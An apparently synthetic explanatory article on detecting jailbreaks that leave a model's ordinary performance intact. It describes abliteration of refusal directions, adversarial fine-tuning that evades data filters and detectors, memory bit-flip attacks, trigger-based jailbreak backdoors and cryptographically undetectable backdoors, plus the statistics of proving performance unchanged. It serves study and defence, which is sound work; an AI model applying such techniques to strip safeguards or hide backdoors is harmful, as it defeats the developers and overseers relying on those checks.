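# Detecting jailbreak attacks that leave benign task performance intact

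## What does it mean for a jailbreak to leave ordinary performance intact?

A jailbreak is an attack that makes a language model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse, such as requests for instructions for building a weapon. Some jailbreaks leave ordinary performance intact, meaning that the model still translates, writes code and answers exam questions about as well as before. Its users therefore notice nothing, and it gets normal scores on standard tests of ability. Detecting such an attack requires examining the model's internal numbers, the prompts coming in, or the model's behaviour in tests written to detect jailbreaks.

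### How a model comes to refuse

A language model computes its answers from its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large collection, where it learns most of what it knows, including harmful knowledge. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which human annotators rate the model's answers and training adjusts the weights so that the model gives more answers like the highly rated ones. Safety fine-tuning is fine-tuning that aims to make the model safer, and its most visible result is that the model refuses harmful requests.

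A model can keep the abilities that safety training teaches it not to use. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites work in which one common form of this training left a model's capacity for toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. Young also cites an estimate that the weights critical to safety make up only about 3% of the total and are separate from those that ordinary tasks rely on, though newer models may spread safety more widely. An attacker who wants harmful answers therefore has little to teach the model and may only need to stop its refusals, leaving the rest unchanged.

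Developers check whether a model refuses harmless requests as well as whether it answers harmful ones, since refusing harmless requests makes it a worse product. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Even a model that no one has tampered with answers some requests it should refuse, so one bad answer is weak evidence of an attack.

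A model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it reads and writes text, are new for every prompt. An attack on the stored weights therefore leaves a lasting mark in the saved file, called a checkpoint, while an attack through the prompt leaves traces only in the text and activations of a single conversation. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, and anybody can then download, alter and re-upload these open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall published weights, and that safeguards are much easier to remove from them.

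### What the attacker changes

Researchers disagree on what counts as a "jailbreak". The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, reserves the word for prompts that a user writes to get round restrictions on a model's output, and classifies the removal of refusals by fine-tuning separately. Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, apply it to an attack on a computer's memory that does not change the prompt. The wider usage suits detection better, because a defender who finds a model answering harmful requests does not know at first what caused it. The usual measure of success, the attack success rate, also applies to different kinds of attack. It is the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers instead of refusing. The traces an attack leaves depend on what the attacker was able to change.

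The simplest attacks change only the prompt, and anyone who can type to the model can try one. An observer sees an unusual prompt and an answer where a refusal was expected, but finds nothing wrong with the checkpoint. Bengio and colleagues mention an initiative in which the public contributed over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They add that many current models resist most of the older techniques, but that people keep finding new ones.

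Other attackers use fine-tuning. Several companies let customers fine-tune a model on examples they upload, and a customer can use this service to undo the model's refusals. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, assembled eight such attacks whose training examples looked harmless one by one and passed content filters. The fine-tuned model may also look fairly safe when a defender tests it with questions it ought to refuse, because many of these attacks take effect only when a request is in a form the attacker has chosen. Missing refusals don't prove that there was an attack, since Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that purely benign training samples can also weaken a model's safety training.

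An attacker can edit the weights of an open-weight model. One such edit, abliteration, removes the model's ability to express refusal by changing a few blocks of weights, without further training. According to Young's summary of the research behind it, refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in the activations, and removing that direction leaves most other behaviour intact. An observer sees that the edited model answers harmful requests from anyone, without special wording, and that its weights differ from the published ones.

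Such models are common. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security firm 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original "uncensored" models posted on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies ready to run on ordinary hardware. The count includes models whose refusals were removed from the weights by methods other than abliteration, such as fine-tuning. 10a Labs searched by keyword and checked the pages of known producers, so the count overrepresents models whose makers advertise the change and mostly misses altered checkpoints shared under innocuous names.

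An attacker can also alter a model's weights in memory after a server has loaded it. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite attacks in which changing 5 to 25 bits was enough to jailbreak a model. The file on disk is unchanged, so inspecting it doesn't reveal the attack. However, the running model's internal values for a fixed test input no longer match a stored reference. Tahmasivand and colleagues checked for this mismatch and detected more than 94% of single-bit changes and nearly all multi-bit changes.

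Unlike these attacks, a jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a secret trigger word, phrase or format. Anyone who doesn't know the trigger sees a capable model that refuses harmful requests. The attacker may plant the backdoor through training data or by offering other developers an altered model to build on. NIST warns that a planted phrase can act as a universal jailbreak, and that some backdoors survive later fine-tuning and even additional safety training.

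### Two senses of "intact"

Leaving performance intact can mean that the altered model keeps its benign utility, which is how well it does on ordinary, harmless tasks. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small open-weight model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, was fine-tuned to stop refusing without setting off a detector. A safety classifier judged the altered model unsafe on all 20 harmful prompts in the final test. The altered model scored 0.58 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans dozens of subjects, compared with 0.59 for the original. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it scored 0.51 compared with 0.57. Hardly any user would notice the drop on MMLU, but the drop on GSM8K is big enough to matter to someone who relies on the model for arithmetic, so whether this model counts as intact depends partly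 on which test is used.

The claim can also mean that a jailbroken model answers with its full skill. That is a separate question, because a model may comply with a harmful request but answer it badly. Young cites a case in which removing refusals raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. The "jailbreak tax" is researchers' term for the fraction of normal accuracy that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak.

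A jailbreak can preserve either benign utility or the model's skill in its jailbroken answers without preserving both. An attack through the prompt cannot reduce benign utility, because it doesn't change the weights or affect other users' conversations, but the answers it extracts may be poor. Benign utility affects whether anyone will notice the attack, and the skill that remains in the jailbroken answers affects how much harm the attacker can do with them.

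Backdoored models also keep refusing harmful requests as long as the trigger is absent. A modest set of harmful test questions will usually expose an abliterated model, which has lost its refusals for everyone, but a backdoored model will pass the same test. Harmless questions don't help either. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, reason that the trigger has no effect on general capability, so the model answers ordinary prompts in much the same way with or without it. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish backdoors from a general drift in safety behaviour that needs no trigger, and they note that a single attack can produce both.

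### Who has to notice, and what they can see

Four kinds of defender face this problem, and they differ in what they can inspect.

| Who has to detect the attack | What it can see | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A company that offers fine-tuning | The customer's training data, and the model before and after fine-tuning | Whether to release the fine-tuned model to the customer |
| A model-sharing platform | The uploaded weights, and perhaps a reference model | Whether a checkpoint needs review |
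| A company that uses a third party's model | Text only: the prompts it sends and the answers it gets | Whether to act on a given prompt |
| An operator that runs its own model | Prompts, answers and activations | Whether to step in while the model is answering |

The reference model in the second row is a trusted, untampered version that the platform compares with a suspect checkpoint. Hurtado argues that a platform needs its answer before anyone deploys the model, and that filters on a running model's output cannot supply it because they evaluate pieces of text, not the checkpoint. The company in the third row is in the weakest position. Yi and colleagues describe a supplier who offers a backdoored model that meets the customer's needs, such as working in a particular language, but withholds the weights. They call a defender who sees only the model's text a black-box defender. A gray-box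 defender also sees the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs, and a white-box defender has the weights. The operator in the last row normally has the weights too, so it can run a platform's checks as well as its own.

### How to read a detector's results

Most detectors give each case a suspicion score and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose a detector gives ten attacks the scores 95, 90, 88, 85, 80, 75, 70, 60, 45 and 35, and ten harmless cases the scores 65, 40, 38, 32, 25, 20, 15, 10, 8 and 5. With the threshold at 50, it flags eight of the attacks and one of the harmless cases. Its detection rate, the share of attacks it flags, is 80%, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 10%. Lowering the threshold to 30 catches all ten attacks but also flags four harmless cases. With a threshold of 66, the detector flags no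 harmless cases but misses three attacks.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless case. In the example, the attack scores higher in 95 of the 100 possible pairings of an attack with a harmless case, so the AUROC is 0.95. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

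Hurtado obtained the same AUROC on real checkpoints, 57 without working refusals and 37 with harmless edits. At the chosen threshold, the detector flagged 53 of the 57 models without working refusals (a detection rate of 0.93) and about 5 of the 37 harmless ones (a false positive rate of 0.14). At that false positive rate, a platform would flag about 140 of every 1,000 harmless uploads. Hurtado recommends reviewing flagged models rather than rejecting them automatically.

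A detector can have a good AUROC and still catch few attacks at the low false positive rates that a large service needs. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent, a language model that investigates other models with a set of tools, and compared several toolkits. When the agent could only read the training data, its AUROC was 0.849 and it caught 23.1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. With the fullest toolkit, its AUROC fell to 0.811 but it caught 56.2% of attacks at the same false positive rate. The 56.2% figure is fragile because each toolkit was tested in 100 audits of harmless models, so a rate of 1% amounts to one false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, the detection rate fell to 6.2%.

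## Why do output checks and ordinary tests miss such an attack?

Companies usually run standard tests of a language model's ability and safety before release. Once the model is in use, they may also pass its answers through an output monitor, a filter that judges the answers by their text alone. These checks can expose a model that has become incompetent or openly harmful, but a jailbroken model may be neither in ordinary use.

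### Refusal is largely separate from skill

An attacker could not leave ordinary performance intact if a model's refusals were tangled up with its other abilities. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed how loosely the two are connected. While a model processes a prompt, its activations at any one layer form a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers collected these points for a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and averaged each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

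refusal direction = average activations on harmful instructions − average activations on harmless instructions

The refusal direction points from a model's typical activations on harmless prompts towards its typical activations on harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. When they erased it from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. Adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, and one declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Since refusal changed in both experiments, the direction helps to cause refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

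They then permanently removed the direction from the weights and ran standard tests. For the largest model in each of five families, scores on MMLU, GSM8K and ARC (a set of science exam questions) changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and some rose. Only scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell for all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers point out that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

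The edit removed refusals more completely from some models than others. When each model ran with its default system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, the attack success rate on 159 harmful requests ranged from 4.4% for Llama-2 70B to 84.3% for Qwen 14B. Without system prompts, the range was 61.0% to 79.9%.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports several directions that control refusal independently, as well as whole cones of directions that all control it. Removing some of these has milder side effects than removing the single direction identified earlier. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA before any change, 52.8 without the original direction and 56.7 without a new one. Across the models tested, the loss on TruthfulQA was on average 40% smaller with the new directions, so a defender can't rely on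 a large drop in that score as a sign of tampering.

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as missing information in a question. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that many of them clearly differed. Strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more of everything. Removing the safety direction, by contrast, sharply reduced safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. An altered model can therefore still seem appropriately cautious to someone who never makes a harmful request.

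A model may also represent harm and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and showed that the harmfulness signal can persist when a jailbreak suppresses refusal. *HARC* (2026) found the same separation while a model reads a prompt and while it writes an answer. An operator who can read the model's activations may therefore find signs of harm that don't appear in the answer.

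Developers have changed their training methods since 2024, and newer models might be harder to alter without damage. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer models, removing refusal directions from each model and then giving it 972 harmful prompts. The newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. Among the four pairs of larger models, only the OLMo pair's 37-point increase clearly exceeded Young's estimate of the variation between repeated runs. Refusal had thus become harder to remove from some models, but not from all of them.

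The ability scores in Young's study also stayed close to the originals in most cases. Across 42 edited models, the average score over five tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Scores on single tests sometimes fell further, and one edited OLMo model lost 13.2 points on a programming test. Ordinary tests can catch a loss that large, but whether they can catch smaller ones depends on how precise the benchmark is. Some edits posted publicly by other people were more effective. One public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused only 1.4% of the harmful prompts, compared with 89.9% for the original, and its average ability score stayed within 1 point.

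Defences can make removal harder without preventing it. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) modified Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reduce the attack success rate of the standard removal method from 85% to 1.8%. Attackers who adapted to the defence still reached 65%.

### A test without the trigger says nothing about it

Unlike an abliterated model, a backdoored one passes harmful test questions that lack the trigger, and asking more of them doesn't help. If the backdoor is completely inactive without its trigger, the model gives each possible answer to a trigger-free prompt with the same probability as a clean model. The answers therefore don't change the odds that the model has a backdoor, no matter how many such prompts the tester tries. The standard safety tests in audits of fine-tuned models have the same limit when their harmful questions lack the trigger. A large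 test could still reveal a badly planted backdoor by detecting its side effects on the model's other answers.

The tester's position is slightly better if the trigger might turn up in the test prompts by chance. Let *p* be the firing rate, the share of prompts that set off the backdoor in a way the tester would notice. If the tester draws *n* prompts independently, the chance that none of them sets it off is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, a clean result excludes only those values of *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The borderline case is

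(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three: *n* clean samples exclude only firing rates above about 3/*n*. A clean run of 300 prompts excludes rates above 1%. If a model refused all 972 of Young's harmful prompts, that would exclude rates above about 0.3%. Excluding a rate of one in a million takes just under three million clean prompts.

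Triggers can easily be rarer than that. A trigger made of three words in a fixed order, each chosen from 10,000 common words, is one of a trillion possibilities. The attacker already knows the trigger and can use it at will, so a low firing rate on random prompts gives little protection.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this mismatch with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tries the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. However, the company has built the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the amount requested, gets it approved, and the company can sell this service to customers. The bank's test measures accuracy on typical applications, and the altered ones are far too rare to affect the result.

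### Harmless prompts can't expose the trigger

The trigger could appear in ordinary traffic unnoticed, because it hardly changes the answers to harmless prompts. Someone who asks for a soup recipe gets the recipe with or without the trigger. Yi and colleagues therefore argue that a defender has to test with harmful questions.

The backdoor is visible only when a prompt contains both the trigger and a harmful request. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, one in 1,000 is harmful, and the two are independent. Both then occur together in one prompt in a million, and by the rule of three an observer would need about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing such a case. Months of clean logs from a service with few harmful requests may therefore contain no useful evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

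Harmless requests that sound dangerous are a partial exception. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse these by mistake, so turning off refusals changes their answers. Young gave the 42 edited models 350 harmless prompts, many from a test of mistaken refusals, and refusals fell significantly in 41 of the models. Those edits needed no trigger, but a trigger that suppresses refusals in general should have a similar effect on prompts that contain it. Users may still not notice a problem, because answering more reasonable questions looks like an improvement.

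### An answer's meaning can depend on the prompt

An output monitor can flag an answer that is harmful on its face without any information about what produced it, whether a backdoor, an edited checkpoint or an unusual prompt. But jailbroken answers share no fixed sign that it could check for. Yi and colleagues note that many earlier backdoors forced a model to give one particular label, whatever the input. A jailbreak backdoor instead makes the model follow each harmful request, so the answers vary with the requests.

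A monitor that reads only the answer may also have too little information to judge it. The reply "Yes, that amount is enough" is harmless in a conversation about paint and could be dangerous in one about poison. The monitor receives the same input in both cases, so it has to give the same score and will flag both replies or neither. For text that is equally common in harmless and harmful conversations, its detection rate equals its false positive rate at every threshold, which is no better than guessing.

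Training a better output monitor can't solve this problem, because the missing information is in the prompt. Exchange classifiers at least have that information, because they read the prompt together with the answer. How much the problem matters in practice depends on how many harmful answers look innocent on their own.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in some settings no practical test can detect a backdoor. In their setup, a dishonest trainer builds a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes and keeps a secret key. The key lets the trainer flip the classifier's decision on any input by changing that input slightly. The paper calls the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient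 if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

One of their theorems applies to a tester with query access, who can send inputs to the classifier and read its outputs but cannot look inside. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, an undetectable backdoor exists for every procedure for training a classifier. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original would be as hard as forging a signature. The theorem therefore guarantees that the two have practically the same accuracy.

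Access to the weights would not help the tester find such an input either, but it might reveal that the classifier contains a signature check, since this construction does not hide it.

The other main theorem covers a tester who has the complete weights and the training data. It gives a stronger guarantee but for far fewer models, namely networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If so, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, even by inspecting every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. Checking that the trainer ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data would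 not expose these backdoors, because the trainer tampers only with the random numbers.

Neither theorem is about language models. The one for query access should carry over fairly well, because it doesn't depend on how the original classifier works, and choosing between refusing and complying is also a decision between two classes. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, cites work from 2024 in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claim that a defender who has the weights still can't elicit the hidden behaviour. This is weaker than undetectability, because the weights might still look unusual.

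The theorem for access to the weights applies much less well to language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their hidden backdoor could survive even one round of further training. Their proof therefore gives no reason to think that inspecting a language model's weights must fail.

### Most known attacks fall short of that standard

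An undetectable backdoor is possible in theory, but attackers usually plant backdoors by simpler means, such as adding poisoned examples to the training data. Kaneko proved that a backdoor can't have cryptographic protection if the model learns the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels on such examples. If training on 10,000 labelled examples teaches a model to recognise triggers it hasn't seen, a defender with as many examples of the same kind can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's own training fails.

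Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using triggers that followed a secret numerical rule. When the rule was learnable, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender's reconstructions reached 0.85 to 0.93. When the rule was chosen to be hard to learn, both scored about 0.5, which is chance. On three backdoors from earlier research, average accuracy was 0.79 to 0.90 for the attacker and 0.80 to 0.88 for the defender. Kaneko also reports that every known cryptographic backdoor relies on a method other than poisoning labels, such as changing the weights directly.

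This result helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an incident. It doesn't show how to discover that a backdoor exists, which Kaneko treats as a separate problem. In one experiment, the defender had only the backdoored model and used an existing search method to find likely triggers. The search worked when the trigger combined up to eight pieces of text, but mostly failed with ten. The backdoored models in that experiment also always gave the same reply, which gave the search a fixed target. Yi and colleagues argue that such searches depend heavily on a fixed target and are ineffective against jailbreak backdoors, whose answers change with every request.

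## How do researchers measure that ordinary performance is intact?

When researchers report that an attack leaves a model's ordinary performance intact, they usually mean that its scores on a few tests stayed close to those of the original model. They have not agreed on how large a drop in scores is acceptable, and each kind of test misses some damage that another would detect.

### Exams and conversations

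Researchers most often measure accuracy on questions with known answers, such as those in MMLU, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Li and colleagues call this clean accuracy when the inputs contain no trigger. Researchers generally consider performance intact if accuracy falls by no more than about one percentage point. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted jailbreak backdoors in several models and judged that this had minimal effect on general utility. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 48.3% to 47.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 71.3% to 70.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 77.2% to 76.4% for Gemma 4 12B.

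Losses can differ between benchmarks even more than they did for Hurtado's altered model. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edited two models to make their refusals harder to remove, then measured how the edits affected performance. Gemma 2 9B lost 4.9 points on MMLU but 22.6 points on GSM8K, where its accuracy fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Benchmarks run with ordinary prompts also can't measure the jailbreak tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak.

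Most people use these models for conversation, which exams barely test. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations, and a strong language model grades each answer from 1 to 10. Researchers consider performance intact if the average grade changes little. Because there are so few conversations and the judge can make mistakes, the test can detect rambling or incoherent answers but not a slight decline. Muhamed and colleagues report the MT-Bench grade alongside MMLU and the attack success rate, because a model that produces gibberish gives no harmful answers and would otherwise look safe. They describe their defended Llama model as still coherent under adaptive attacks because its grade stayed at 5.82 or above, but its answers could still have worsened enough for regular users to notice.

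### Predicting ordinary text

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the researcher records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of *T* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) × sum of ln(probability of each token))

Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Because models divide text into tokens differently, Truong used bits per byte, a related measure that doesn't depend on the division. Truong's defence raised Llama 3 8B's bits per byte on a large collection of general text by about 2%, from 0.767 to 0.780, and Gemma 2 9B's by 18%.

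Good text prediction and maths accuracy don't imply that a model still refuses harmful requests. Truong also tested an older defence that damaged Llama's safety. It improved bits per byte from 0.767 to 0.743 and GSM8K accuracy from 70.2% to 74.2%, but raised the attack success rate from 2% to 42%.

### Refusing too little or too much

For a jailbreak backdoor, researchers also measure the false-trigger rate, the share of harmful prompts without the trigger that the model answers anyway. They count refusal behavior as intact if this rate is close to the original model's. Zhang and colleagues found rates of 0% for their three original models and 0.5% to 1.4% for the backdoored ones. If they used the same 208 harmful prompts as for the attack success rate, the backdoored models answered between one and three of them. An earlier type of backdoor they tested for comparison had a false-trigger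 rate of 98.1%, so it had effectively removed refusals even for users without the trigger. A low rate shows only that the model still refuses prompts like those in the test.

The result depends on how researchers recognise a refusal. Li and colleagues search for phrases such as "I cannot", but note that this doesn't show whether the refusal was effective, since a model may apologise and then help. Young compared phrase matching with WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise refusals. Across 42 edited models, the two methods agreed on average, but their results for individual models differed by an average of 7 points. A difference of a few points between studies that used different methods therefore means little.

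XSTest measures needless refusals. It contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 prompts that a model should refuse. Researchers usually call the model intact if it refuses no more of the harmless prompts than before. But a model that never refuses gets a perfect score on those prompts, so the score is informative only alongside the score on the harmful prompts.

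### How far the outputs have moved

Researchers can also compare the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to each possible next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P*(*x*) is the original model's probability for token *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the altered model's, then

KL divergence = sum over all tokens *x* of *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

The KL divergence between the original model and the altered one is zero when both assign the same probabilities. Suppose the original starts its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and with "I" 10% of the time, while the altered model does so 80% and 20% of the time. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04.

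Young computed this divergence for the first token of answers to 100 harmless prompts and selected edited models with an average of at most 0.1. Models that meet this limit can still differ later in their answers, and the limit did not protect the models' abilities. Across 56 modified models, the change in ability scores had almost no correlation with the first-token divergence (−0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1), and the two largest losses occurred in models that met the limit.

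A measure that covers whole answers did better. Young had the original model answer 350 harmless prompts, then gave those answers to both the original and edited models and averaged the difference in log-probability per token. A value of 0.1 means that the edited model gives the original's tokens probabilities about 10% lower on average. This distance ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 for the 42 main edited models. Its correlation with the change in ability was −0.48, so models with larger distances tended to lose more ability. The distance doesn't distinguish worse answers from merely different ones.

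### Training data and agents

Attacks through fine-tuning services have to get past the company's check of the uploaded data, so researchers report how often a moderation model flags the examples. They call the data inconspicuous if it is flagged about as often as harmless data. *TrojanPraise* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2026) tested fine-tuning data written to look benign, and two moderation models flagged it only 7 and 3 percentage points more often than ordinary instruction data. A low flag rate doesn't mean the training is safe. After fine-tuning on the ordinary data alone, the seven models in that study answered between 36% and 43% of harmful requests.

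Xie and colleagues tested normal use with 50 everyday questions, and between 70% and 75% of the answers met their quality threshold. With only 50 questions, chance can move the rate by about 12 percentage points in either direction, so this test could miss a decline that users would find obvious.

AgentDojo is a benchmark for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a bank account. It hides malicious instructions in the data the agent reads and measures how often the agent still completes the user's task. Performance counts as intact if this rate is close to the rate without an attack. A hijacked agent may complete both the user's task and the attacker's, so researchers also need to report how often the attacker succeeds. AgentDojo tests attacks through the data an agent reads, so a good result is weak evidence about attacks that alter the model's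 weights.

### What three evaluations from 2026 report

No study uses all of these measures. The table compares the main results of three studies from 2026.

| Measurement | Zhang and colleagues | Truong | Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge exam | MMLU-Pro | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
| Math problems | No | GSM8K | GSM8K |
| Graded conversations | No | No | No |
| Prediction of ordinary text | No | Bits per byte | No |
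| False-trigger rate | Yes | No trigger involved | No trigger involved |
| Needless refusals | No | No | Yes |
| Distance from the original's outputs | No | No | Yes |
| Agent tasks | No | No | No |

The gaps in each study's tests limit what it can claim. Zhang and colleagues could have missed a loss in arithmetic like the one Truong found in Gemma. Truong's defence is meant to preserve refusals, so it might also have made the models refuse harmless requests, and the main results would not show whether it did. Young used the broadest set of tests, which also covers programming and following instructions, but nobody graded how the edited models hold a conversation.

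### How large a loss a benchmark can detect

Even a suitable exam may have too few questions to reveal a small loss. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from all the similar questions that one could have used. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on the whole population. For *n* questions marked right or wrong and a score of *p*,

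standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a score of 70% has a standard error of about 0.39 points. If the original model scores 70% and the altered one 69%, and the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or 0.55 points. The one-point drop is about 1.8 standard errors. Researchers usually require 1.96 to call a change in either direction significant, so the drop would not be significant even with this many questions, though it would be in a one-sided test for losses, where the threshold is 1.64.

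Showing that the loss is smaller than one point takes still more questions. Suppose that the altered model is in fact exactly as good as the original at 70%. The researcher wants at most a 5% risk of wrongly ruling out a loss of one point, and an 80% chance of succeeding when there is no loss. These requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors, so the number of questions for each model is

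*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.01² ≈ 26,000

That is nearly twice the size of MMLU.

This calculation wastes information because both models answer the same questions. An altered copy will mostly get the same ones right and wrong as the original, and those questions can't show which model is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a rule for paired comparisons, in which the standard error of the difference in scores is about √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. For two unrelated models that each score 70%, *d* would be 42%, which again requires 26,000 questions. If *d* is only 5% for an altered model and its original, about 3,100 questions are enough.

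Pairing also changes the conclusion about the one-point fall. If *d* is 5%, the two models differ on 702 of MMLU's questions, and a one-point fall means the altered model lost about 421 correct answers and gained about 281. With pairing, the standard error is 0.19 points, so the fall is more than five standard errors and almost certainly real. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing, combined with averaging several answers to each question, can detect differences several times smaller than a simple comparison can.

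Many benchmarks are much smaller than MMLU, so they can miss larger losses. The smallest loss that a paired comparison detects 80% of the time, at the usual two-sided threshold, is about 2.8 × √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the share of questions on which the two models differ and *n* is the number of questions. If the models differ on 10% of the 164 problems in one of Young's programming benchmarks, the comparison reliably detects only losses of about 7 points or more. Related questions reduce precision further, since ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten separate ones. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark.

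### "No significant drop" is not "equivalent"

Suppose a model scores 70% on 200 questions before an attack and 67% after it. The standard error of the difference for independent runs is 4.6 points, so the drop is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 12, which would be serious. Reporting only that there was no significant drop therefore doesn't show that performance is intact, because the test was too small to rule out a serious loss. This way of reporting also favours small tests, since a drop is less likely to be significant with fewer questions.

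To show that two models perform equivalently, researchers first choose the largest loss that would not matter, then check that the data rule out anything larger. A loss can pass this test and still be statistically significant. If two models differ on 5% of MMLU questions, a measured drop of 0.5 points is 2.6 standard errors and therefore probably real. The data also rule out a loss of more than 0.8 points at the 5% level, so the models are equivalent if the limit is one point. Zhang and colleagues report their MMLU-Pro losses without confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell whether those losses are statistically significant, small enough to count as equivalent, or both.

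Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies a similar standard to changes in a model's behaviour, such as whether it accepts human oversight or seeks more resources than it needs. Kaplan first compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, so any difference between them is noise. When a later comparison finds no change, Kaplan also reports how large a change the comparison could have missed.

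### Abliteration can change decisions that no exam covers

Two models with equivalent exam scores could still behave differently in situations that have no correct answer. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this in July 2026 by having models play the research director of an investment fund. The models had to predict whether the share price of each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, once a week for 18 weeks. Such predictions are close to a coin flip, so a lasting difference between two models reflects their inclination rather than their skill.

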